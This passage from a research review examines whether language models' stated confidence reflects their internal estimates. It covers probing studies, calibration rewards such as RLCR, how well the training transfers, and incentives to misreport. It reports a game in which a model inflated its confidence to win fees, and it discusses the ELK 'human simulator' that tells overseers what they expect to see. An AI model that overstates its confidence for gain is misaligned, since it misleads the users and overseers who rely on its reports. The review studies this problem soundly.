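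*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of stated and internal confidence, covering 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the rating with the probability the model gave to that answer. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135, and a correlation of that size accounts for less than 2% of the variance.

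| Measure | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between rating and answer probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| ECE of the ratings | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation narrowly missed statistical significance, but the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) was clear. Post-training made the ratings less accurate without weakening their correlation with the model's probabilities.

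Much of the weak correlation comes from how little the ratings and probabilities vary. If a model rates nearly every answer 8 or 10, its ratings can't closely track its answer probabilities. In post-trained models, those probabilities also vary little because they are often close to 100%. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel", in which many internal states produce the same rating. The wording of the prompt mostly changed how high the ratings were. Criticism, approval and even irrelevant remarks raised the ratings and weakened their correlation with the probabilities. Asking the model to reflect its internal probabilities made no significant difference.

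When a model's rating disagrees with an internal measure, the rating may be at least as good. Zhang and colleagues rightly do not treat answer probabilities as the true uncertainty. On Miao and Ungar's mathematics problems, the probability of the final answer had an ECE of at least 0.68, far worse than that of the models' own ratings. The forecasting model's statements, described in the first section, separated right forecasts from wrong ones as well as a probe did.

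### Is the information about the model or about the question?

An accuracy probe could work just by recognising hard questions. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model predicted its own successes only slightly better than another model's, and several later studies have looked for this advantage more carefully.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. The predictor's skill mattered more than whether it was judging its own answers.

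Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, pointed out that such comparisons could hide self-knowledge. Models succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe on one model can predict another's success just by detecting its own model's success. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using only the question, and tested them on questions where one model was right and another wrong.

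On factual questions, every model's own activations then predicted its success better than another model's did. In mathematics, a model's own activations gave no advantage, and on one set of word problems, probes trained on another model's activations were usually better. The advantage on factual questions appeared only from the early-to-middle layers onwards, which fits the idea that it reflects whether a model has recalled a particular fact.

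The advantage was small, though. With a 32-billion-parameter model added to the comparison, the reported figures for Gemma on TriviaQA imply an average AUROC of about 0.53 for the model's own probe and 0.50 for the best outside probe. At the best layer, the values were about 0.56 and 0.48. The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any signal about its own model's success predicts the wrong outcome on questions where the two models disagree.

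These results bear directly on Miao and Ungar's experiment, which measured calibration gains on mathematics problems with a probe that read only the question. Ashuach and colleagues used an overlapping set of problems and two of the same model families, and found that another model's activations predicted success about as well as the model's own. Miao and Ungar's probe was probably detecting how hard each problem was, which is still useful information for a user about the model's chance of being right. But a different model of similar ability could probably supply the same information, so the result is weak evidence that the model has access to its own reliability.

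Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested models' access to their own knowledge in a setting where that knowledge could be measured directly. A language model gives a probability to any sentence, so comparing the probabilities of two nearly identical sentences shows which one it treats as better English. They also asked 21 open models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, which sentence was better or whether a sentence was acceptable.

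Song and colleagues tested whether models consult their own probabilities when asked about grammar. If they do, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a closely related model. Some of the models compared were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. After allowing for how similar the models were, the study found no better match with a model's own probabilities. The models judged grammar well both when asked directly and when assessed by their probabilities, but they seemed to answer the question afresh instead of reporting those probabilities. A second experiment on predicting words gave the same result. Neither experiment concerned whether an answer was correct, and none of the models had training in self-report, so the findings don't rule out self-knowledge about factual answers. They do show that accurate answers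 about a subject are not evidence of access to internal states.

### When the probe makes the same mistake

If a model's inner estimate is better than its stated one, it should reveal at least some of the wrong answers that the model confidently judges correct. Lu (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* with four post-trained models of up to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then judged whether its answers were correct. These judgements were usually right, so a probe trained to detect correct answers might instead be detecting answers that the model would judge correct.

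Lu therefore looked at right answers that the model firmly rejected and wrong answers that it firmly endorsed. A probe for correctness should rank the right answers higher. Lu fitted simple probes to correct and incorrect answers on one subject and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the probes tended to rank the wrong answers higher. The chance that a wrong but endorsed answer scored above a right but rejected one ranged from 57% to 87%.

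The activations came from the end of the answer, before Lu asked for a judgement. This fits the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that models store an evaluation of their answer as soon as they give it. If a probe mainly reads that evaluation, it will miss the errors the model is most confident about, which users most need to know about.

Lu selected these conflicts deliberately, so they don't show how often probes fail in ordinary use. The test also covered only linear probes, and more flexible ones might do better. But a probe that predicts correctness well on average may still add little to what the model would say if asked whether its answer was right.

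### Do models act on their own confidence?

A model's behaviour would give better evidence that it can use its self-knowledge. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied whether models decline the questions they are least confident about. The researchers turned 1,000 hard factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. Each model first had to answer, which gave a measure of its confidence, and then saw the same questions with a fifth option to decline.

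OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily relevant information could be found, with an effect about ten times as large as that of any other factor in a combined analysis. GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. Three other models, from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, behaved similarly. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the questions.

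However, GPT-4o made only limited use of this information. Declining more than half the questions raised its accuracy from 63.7% to just 69.1% on those it answered. On a separate set of questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, a model with that AUROC could have declined the 56.6% of questions it was least confident about and answered about 94% of the rest correctly. Most of the useful information in GPT-4o's probabilities therefore had no effect on its decisions.

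To get causal evidence, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B using the difference between its average activations on questions it had answered correctly with more confidence and those it had answered correctly with less. Steering towards low confidence made the model decline 66.5% of new questions, compared with 7.0% when steering towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, shifts in confidence accounted for about two thirds of the effect, and changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision accounted for about a quarter.

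This result is less decisive than it sounds because the researchers defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the option to decline. The model declined exactly when that option was the most probable, so steering its confidence was very close to steering the decision itself. The researchers also used this difference to measure shifts in confidence. Accuracy on the questions the model still answered was 59.2% when it declined most often and 53.7% when it declined least often. Steering therefore changed how willing the model was to answer much more than how well it chose which questions to answer.

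In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, much as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. Both the threshold and the models' earlier confidence strongly affected whether they declined to answer, which suggests that models can adjust how they use their confidence when instructed. But this ability is fragile, because Gemma barely responded to the original wording and the researchers had to generate 20 paraphrases and pick the one that worked best.

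The stated ratings also helped predict which questions each model would decline, even after controlling for its answer probabilities. This is surprising because the ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues infer that ratings and probabilities each capture part of a richer internal signal.

### Present, usable and reported

The evidence fits three ordered levels. Information about reliability is present if an outside procedure can extract it, usable if the model's own behaviour depends on it appropriately without further training, and reported if the model's stated confidence matches it.

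| Rung | Evidence for it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Probes predict accuracy in open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters | Much of the information concerns the question, and probes can share the model's confident errors |
| Usable | Four models tended to decline questions on which they were less confident | GPT-4o was far less selective than its probabilities allowed |
| Reported | Gemma's ratings draw on a stored evaluation and have an AUROC of 0.71 | Across 30 models, ratings followed answer probabilities only weakly |

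The evidence is strong for the lowest rung, at least for questions with checkable answers, but moderate for the middle rung and weak for the top one. A model that overstates its confidence therefore often contains a better estimate, in the sense that a probe can produce one, but it's less clear that the model could have stated it.

A direct test would be to change the accuracy signal and see whether the stated rating changes too. Miao and Ungar steered only along the direction for stated confidence, so their results don't show whether the accuracy signal influences the rating. If it doesn't, training would have to create that connection. If the signal already affects whether the model answers, training may only need to reward the model for expressing it in its stated confidence.

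Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, so all the experiments used open models, with at most 32 billion parameters. For larger systems such as GPT-4o, the evidence comes only from their outputs, so it's still unknown whether the most capable models of 2026 have the same gap between the estimate a probe can read from their activations and the confidence stated in their answers.

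## Can accurate reporting be trained, and does it carry over to new tasks?

Ordinary reward training reinforces correct answers regardless of the confidence stated with them. Developers can change this mainly by rewarding accurate statements of confidence or by giving the model examples of them to imitate. Both methods work well on the kinds of questions used in training. Whether they also work on other subjects and formats matters more, because developers can't train a model on every question users will ask.

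### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it, and then state a confidence between 0 and 1. They rewarded each attempt with

R = y − (p − y)²

where p is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the usual reward for correctness. The second subtracts the Brier score for that answer. A right answer given with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer given with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

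If the answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected reward is q minus the expected Brier score derived in the first section:

q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (p − q)²

The stated confidence p affects only the squared gap between p and q, the answer's chance of being right. The expected reward is therefore highest when p equals q, where it is q². Because q² rises with q, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If "Canberra" has a 60% chance of being right and "Sydney" 40%, then with accurate confidence "Canberra" earns 0.36 on average and "Sydney" earns 0.16.

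The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with log loss would bring this problem back even with the correctness term. Answering "Canberra" with an accurate 60% confidence would earn about −0.07 on average, while the absurd answer with 0% confidence would still earn 0. The model would gain by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that other proper scoring rules work as long as their scores are bounded, since a large enough reward for correctness can then outweigh them.

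This reward does not restore sampling confidence. Like the plain correctness reward, it is highest when the model always gives its most likely answer. A model that maximized it would answer "Canberra" every time with a stated confidence of 60%, so repeated sampling would not reveal its uncertainty.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They first removed some of the necessary paragraphs. In a separate run, they trained the base model on mathematics. They tested each version on the subject it had been trained on and on five or six other question sets.

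| Training | Accuracy, same subject | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with HotpotQA runs) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| None (compared with mathematics runs) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
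| Mathematics, correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. It also raised the AUROC on the other question sets, which a model could not do just by lowering all its confidence scores. But an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still high, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge.

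The model trained only for correctness had never practised stating a confidence, so unfamiliarity with the format may explain some of its poor results. Prompting it to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### Why the stated numbers stay bunched

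Reinforcement learning can reward a statement only if the model makes it. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, three current open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers before any calibration training. Their stated confidence clustered at the same few high values whether the answers were right or wrong.

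The training signal for each confidence value is the probability that the model gives that value, multiplied by how far its expected reward exceeds the model's average reward. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model gives a confidence of 95% on 99 of 100 attempts and 40% on the other. The signal towards 40% is only about 0.003, even though that value has a much higher expected reward. If the model gave the two values equally often, the signal would be about 0.076, or 25 times as strong.

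Training can improve a model's average calibration by shifting the confidence value it usually reports, without teaching it to vary its confidence with the question. After RLCR training, the open model Qwen3-8B was 39.1% less accurate on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To fix this, the researchers add a stage of supervised training before the training with rewards. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. They then select equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model trains on low targets as often as high ones.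 They train the model's stated confidence on every example but its reasoning only on examples with right answers.

With this preparation, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions, which were outside the training subject. Its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on general questions. The preparation also improved four other reward methods on all these measures. The researchers write that RLCR without the preparation failed to improve discrimination during training, but in their benchmark averages its AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.72 to 0.82. Bunching therefore seems to limit the benefit of a calibration reward but not eliminate it.

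### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model can state its confidence before it works on a question or after it has an answer. If it solves a problem on 60% of its attempts, its confidence before reasoning should be 60%. After reasoning, it should adjust that confidence, since it may have noticed a mistake or checked the result by a second method.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state both numbers, with a separate target for each. The first number's target is the share of several attempts at the problem that succeeded, and the second's is whether this attempt succeeded. If the 60% success rate were the target for the second number too, training would penalise the model for taking account of the slip it had noticed.

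The method was used to train models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics. In the smaller model, it lowered the ECE on new mathematics problems to 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR and 0.211 for a correctness reward alone. In the larger model, the advantage over RLCR nearly disappeared (0.022 against 0.029), and RLCR had a slightly higher AUROC. Another method, which asked for confidence only before reasoning, reached an ECE of 0.023 in the larger model, but its AUROC was 0.508, which is close to chance. The resulting model was very close to System A, which states its average accuracy every time.

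Finlay and colleagues also trained versions with the two targets swapped. The swapped 7B model was about as well calibrated as the original on mathematics but worse on three sets of questions from other subjects. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, its ECE was 0.529, against 0.296 for the original. The swapped 30B model was also worse on all three sets, but this comparison is less well controlled because the swapped model's preliminary training stage lasted 400 steps and the original's lasted 100.

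Reasoning changed the stated confidence only slightly. On questions from other subjects, the 7B model raised its confidence by an average of 5 points when its answer was right and lowered it by an average of 4 points when it was wrong. Its final confidence still depended mostly on the estimate it had made from the question alone.

### Learning from the model's own consistency

In supervised training, each example supplies a good confidence value, so the model doesn't have to find one by trial and error. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, built such examples for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They measured how often each model's sampled answers to a question agreed, then checked how often answers at each level of agreement were right. If answers with 80% agreement were right 65% of the time, they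 trained the model to state about 65% confidence in those answers.

The method therefore corrects the model's sampling confidence and trains the model to state the result. The training targets come from the model's own consistency rather than the truth of each answer, although the correction does require a set of marked answers. Once trained, the model can state its confidence after a single attempt.

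GPT-4.1-mini's confidence reports became much more accurate in the subjects it was trained on. Its ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.05 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), from 0.75 to 0.04 on grade-school word problems, and from 0.41 to 0.08 on trivia. Its AUROC rose on all three, most on the word problems, where it went from 0.53 to 0.76. Accuracy hardly changed, so the better discrimination did not come from getting more questions right.

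Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, tried to train confidence reporting without answers marked right or wrong. They took a model's reply to a multiple-choice question, replaced its stated confidence with the probability the model had given to the answer letter, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the edited reply. They wanted the model to report that probability faithfully, whether or not it was accurate.

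| Model | Average gap between statement and probability, before | After | Rank correlation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 points | 5.0 points | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0 points | 48.9 points | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7 points | 44.0 points | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Only Gemma improved consistently, and both its stated confidence and its answer probabilities were already mostly above 90%. The researchers acknowledge that training may just have pushed more of its stated confidence into that range. DPO may also be poorly suited to this task, because it teaches the model to prefer one number to another without rewarding it for coming close. Even if the method had worked on all three models, it would have copied any overconfidence that post-training had put into the answer probabilities.

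### Does training create the signal or expose it?

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues argued that prompting alone does not produce good calibration, and that a model needs training on its own answers, marked right or wrong. About a thousand marked answers were enough to beat the alternatives they tested. But the training had to adjust the network's internal features, since a simple readout on top of the unchanged network did worse. They also found that many models could learn to estimate the reliability of other models' answers, which suggests that such training partly teaches a general skill at judging answers.

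On the rival view, the model already has the information, and training only connects it to the output. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) supports this view for one kind of report but not another. Guo, Gu and colleagues trained one version of a model to state a confidence after its answer, and another to write a marker reading "uncertain" during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable.

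For the first version, a right answer earned 2p − p² and a wrong one lost p², which is the RLCR reward written out. The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The second version earned 5 points for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, nothing for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If q is the chance of being right, using the marker pays when

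3.5q > 5q − 2(1 − q)

which is when q is below about 57%. This reward therefore teaches a yes-or-no warning with a fixed threshold, and no probability. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but the share of replies with a proper final answer also rose from 59% to almost 100%, which probably accounts for some of that gain.

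The researchers then compared the activations before and after training, at the points in the text where each signal appeared. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when the pattern of similarities between the activations for different inputs is unchanged. CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer of the version that stated a final confidence, but fell steadily in the later layers of the version that used the marker, even though training had changed the weights of both by similar amounts. Guo and colleagues conclude that training for final confidence sharpened an existing structure, while the marker required the model to build a new internal state.

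The contrast is informative, but training could substantially change how the model represents confidence and still leave CKA near 1. CKA mainly reflects the largest patterns in the activations, and confidence is a single quantity that might occupy a small part of them. The two versions also had different rewards and tasks, so the timing of the signal may not have caused the difference. Nothing in the comparison shows that the untrained model could already distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

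Damani and colleagues provide more direct evidence on that last point, because they tried several ways of reading confidence from the model trained only for correctness. On HotpotQA, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while the average probability of the words in its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 that RLCR achieved. The information was therefore available on this task, but the model's stated confidence did not reflect it. In mathematics, the word probabilities reached only 0.52, a linear probe reached 0.65, and a second network trained in full to judge the answers reached 0.78. Much of the useful information there took further computation to extract, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect.

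Both views therefore seem right about some tasks. Training may only need to connect the stated number to the model's own estimate when a good estimate is easy to read from the model, but it also has to improve the model's judgement when answers are difficult to judge.

Guo and colleagues also compared their reward with a supervised method that they credit to Kapoor and colleagues. The supervised method reduced the share of wrong answers stated with more than 50% confidence from 88.5% to 7.3%. But its ECE was 0.226, compared with 0.036 for the reward, and accuracy fell by about 3 points. Guo and colleagues' version of the method used targets based on how many words an answer shared with the correct one, so these results are weak evidence of how well the original would have done.

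### How far the training carries over

Steyvers and colleagues tested separately whether training carried over to new subjects and whether it carried over between rating one answer and choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to get right. The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini rated single answers in three subjects that were not in its training: common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench).

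| Training task | Misconceptions: AUROC | ECE | Medicine: AUROC | ECE | Law: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Rating single answers | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Comparing two questions | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Training on single answers partly carried over to new subjects. Discrimination improved on medicine, law and common misconceptions, though the gain in law was not statistically significant. Calibration improved in medicine and law but worsened on common misconceptions, where the ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18. The training targets were based on sampling confidence, which Nakkiran and colleagues expected to be unreliable on such questions.

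Training on comparisons barely improved single ratings, except that it lowered the ECE in law. Training on single ratings also did little for comparisons, with a significant gain on only one of two measures in medicine. This weakens the case that training connects one inner estimate to the model's output, because such an estimate should serve both tasks. But the tasks also differ in timing. In a comparison, the model had to choose before answering either question, and the results of Finlay and colleagues suggest that confidence before and after an answer may need separate training.

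Training on both tasks together gave better single ratings than training on either alone. It also improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons in the new subjects, but not Llama's. Developers can therefore train a model to report well in more formats, though the gain seems to come from including those formats in training, not from a general habit the model learns from the first one.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that standard training leaves such gaps because it scores each response separately. A model that states 80% confidence in one answer and 60% in another should pick the first when asked which it is more confident in. If it picks the second, scoring each response separately won't reveal the inconsistency. They propose training objectives that score related responses together. The RLCR model showed the same kind of inconsistency. Its confidences in incompatible answers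 to the same question added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but to more than 100% on other question sets, though the excess was smaller than after training for correctness alone.

Transfer to harder questions is also incomplete. The 30B model that Finlay and colleagues trained on mathematics answered only 5% of SimpleQA correctly. Its ECE was 0.399, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 45%. When trained with a correctness reward alone, the model had an ECE of 0.942, which on the same assumption implies an average of about 99%. Calibration training removed more than half of the excess confidence on a subject it had never covered, but the model's stated confidence would still have badly misled a user.

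Supervised training alone carries over less well when measured by AUROC, which tracks how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. In the work on bunched confidence values, a model given only the supervised stage on mathematics stated lower confidence on general questions, and its ECE there fell from 0.469 to 0.255. But its AUROC also fell slightly, from 0.66 to 0.61. Adding the calibration reward raised the AUROC to 0.71.

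The best case for a more general ability comes from Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked small open models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. They then made many slightly altered copies of each model and gave each copy one point for a right answer and one for a yes or no that matched whether its answer was right. Finally, they moved the original model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best.

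The measure of discrimination, d′, compares how often a model claims to know the questions it gets right with how often it claims to know those it gets wrong. It converts both rates to positions on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first, so 0 means chance. Training raised d′ from 0.29 to 1.02 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had not been trained for this test, scored between 0.68 and 0.95.

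In one of their experiments, the researchers taught a model invented facts, then trained it to judge its own knowledge using ordinary trivia. They report that it also became better at recognising which of the invented facts it knew, even though the training had never asked about them. A model that had only learned which topics tend to be easy should not have improved in this way. The researchers also report gains on other question sets and, after training only in English, in other languages.

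The training therefore teaches more than which subjects to sound doubtful about, but the results don't show a general reporting disposition, which would have to be stable across situations. Most of these studies varied the subject matter, which is the easiest thing to vary, and kept the request for confidence much the same. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the form of the request, most of the benefit disappeared. Nearly all the tests also explicitly told the model to report its confidence, so they don't show whether it would express doubt without being asked.

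## Would a system report its doubts when reporting them costs it something?

In most of the experiments so far, either nothing depended on the confidence a model stated, or the model's reward depended on how accurate that confidence was. In practice, stated confidence often has other consequences. For example, a coding agent that reports 95% confidence may get permission to change the software, while one that reports 45% has to wait for human approval.

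A system could overstate its confidence from habit, reporting 95% for nearly everything, whatever the stakes, because training reinforced confident wording. Another system might report 95% only when that gets the task approved, and 45% for the same task when nothing is at stake. This second system could look perfectly calibrated in an ordinary test with nothing at stake.

### When a proper score stops rewarding the truth

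The Brier score gives a system a reason to state its true probability only if the system gains nothing else from the number it states. Let q again be the chance that an answer is right and p the stated confidence. Misstating the chance costs (p − q)² on average. Suppose that the system also gains b for each unit of stated confidence, perhaps because raters like confident answers. Apart from a constant, its expected payoff is

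b·p − (p − q)²

which is highest at p = q + b/2. If b is 0.2, the best statement is 10 points too high, so 45% becomes 55% and 70% becomes 80%. Anyone who knows b can subtract the 10 points. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, note that a straight-line benefit like this loses no information as long as the statements stay within the scale. Here, everything above 90% becomes 100%, so those cases do become indistinguishable.

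A threshold does more damage. Suppose that the system gains a fixed benefit B if it states at least t, and nothing extra otherwise. If q is below t, the cheapest way to get the benefit is to state exactly t, which costs (t − q)². Overstating therefore pays whenever

B > (t − q)²

With a threshold of 80% and a true chance of 45%, overstating confidence to reach the threshold lowers the expected reward by 0.35² = 0.1225. The calibration reward in the previous section was 1 for a right answer given with full confidence, so a benefit worth about an eighth of that is enough to make overstating worthwhile. At a true chance of 70%, a benefit of just over 0.01 is enough.

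If B is slightly above 0.1225, the system does best by stating 80% confidence in every answer whose true chance of being right is between 45% and 80%. A listener can't recover the differences among these answers by subtracting a constant. If their true chances are evenly spread, these answers are right only 62.5% of the time.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) derive both effects in a more general form in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. They stress that the system need not calculate anything or choose to mislead. If training rewards accuracy and approval together, the combined reward is highest when the system overstates its confidence, and they prove that under certain assumptions training will not settle on calibrated statements. A side benefit during training can therefore produce a habit of overstating that persists after the benefit is gone.

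There are remedies if the size of the benefit is known. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a rented hall. If the forecaster is related to the hall's owner, she gains from predicting rain. Boutilier shows that the mayor can give her a reason to report honestly again by adding a payment that offsets her interest in the decision. If the mayor knows that interest only roughly, he can limit how far she will misreport but generally can't ensure that she reports honestly.

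Lovén and Tarkoma propose accepting the misreporting and raising the threshold to allow for it. Suppose a developer wants to approve only tasks with at least an 80% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.0225 to the system. The developer can require a stated confidence of 95%. The penalty for overstating 80% as 95% is exactly 0.0225, so overstating is just worthwhile. For a task with a 79% chance, the penalty is 0.0256, which is more than approval is worth. The developer therefore approves the right tasks even though many of the stated confidences are inflated. This works only if approval is worth at most (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the system. If it were worth 0.1225, even a required confidence of 100% would let through tasks with a true chance of about 65%.

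Even without a side benefit, a score can fail to reward honest reporting if the system dislikes risk, as *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains. Under the Brier score, for example, stating 50% gives a penalty of 0.25 whatever the outcome. A cautious forecaster might state 50% to make its score certain, even if its average score would be worse.

### A model that earns a fee for each task

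In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tested whether a language model overstates its confidence when it gains from doing so. In their game, an AI agent reports high or low confidence in a task, and a user then either pays it a fee to try the task or does the work herself. The agent gets the fee even if it fails, but after a failure the user may not trust it in the next round.

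Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting can't be a stable outcome of the two-round game. If the user expected honesty, she would treat a failure after a high report as bad luck, so a false high report would earn the agent a fee without any penalty.

The researchers gave the model its true chance of success on each task, so ignorance could not explain a false report. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, while it reported low confidence on less than 2% of the tasks it would probably complete. False reports became more frequent once the game gave the current fee enough weight relative to later fees. The model also estimated how much each report would earn it, and when the estimates differed, it chose the report with the higher estimate 95% of the time.

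In a second test, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to estimate how likely it was to be right. The researchers compared the confidence it stated when asked directly with the confidence it stated in the game.

| Measure | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence in right answers minus wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
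| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The game made the model's confidence less informative as well as too high. The researchers calculated from the first test's reports that a user who took them at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Most of that loss (71%) would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent misreported, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed.

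This is the most direct evidence on whether a model reports its doubts when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. However, it covers only one model, and the reason to bluff came from the game. The experiment shows that a model can use its confidence reports to pursue a payoff, but not that it would do so in ordinary use.

### Questions that nobody can check

The remedies above require someone to score reports against the truth, but sometimes the only available standard is a human's opinion, which may be wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes what can go wrong with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out sequences whose predicted video looks good to humans. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera kept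 showing it in place. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense contain the information that the camera has been tampered with.

The obvious approach is to train a second part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Humans provide the answers in simple cases where they are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the system's internal information into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when a person would be fooled. As long as the humans' answers are right, both reporters give the same answers in training and have the same loss, so the loss doesn't show which one the training has produced.

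Mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get ten wrong. The simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the translator matches only 990.

The same applies to confidence. Suppose a human checker accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. An answer with a 45% chance of being right then has a 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 56% chance of being marked right. A proper scoring rule applied to those marks rewards the system for stating 56%, which is the correct probability that the checker will accept the answer but too high as a probability that the answer is right.

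The calibration training in the previous section mostly avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. The tests of whether that training carried over used such questions too, so they can't show whether a model would report its own estimate on a question where its knowledge and a checker's opinion differed.

Adding a reward for behaving like an honest reporter may not help either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to favour reporters whose answers change with the predicting system's state, as an honest reporter's should. But a human simulator's answers could also change with that state if it used the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible.

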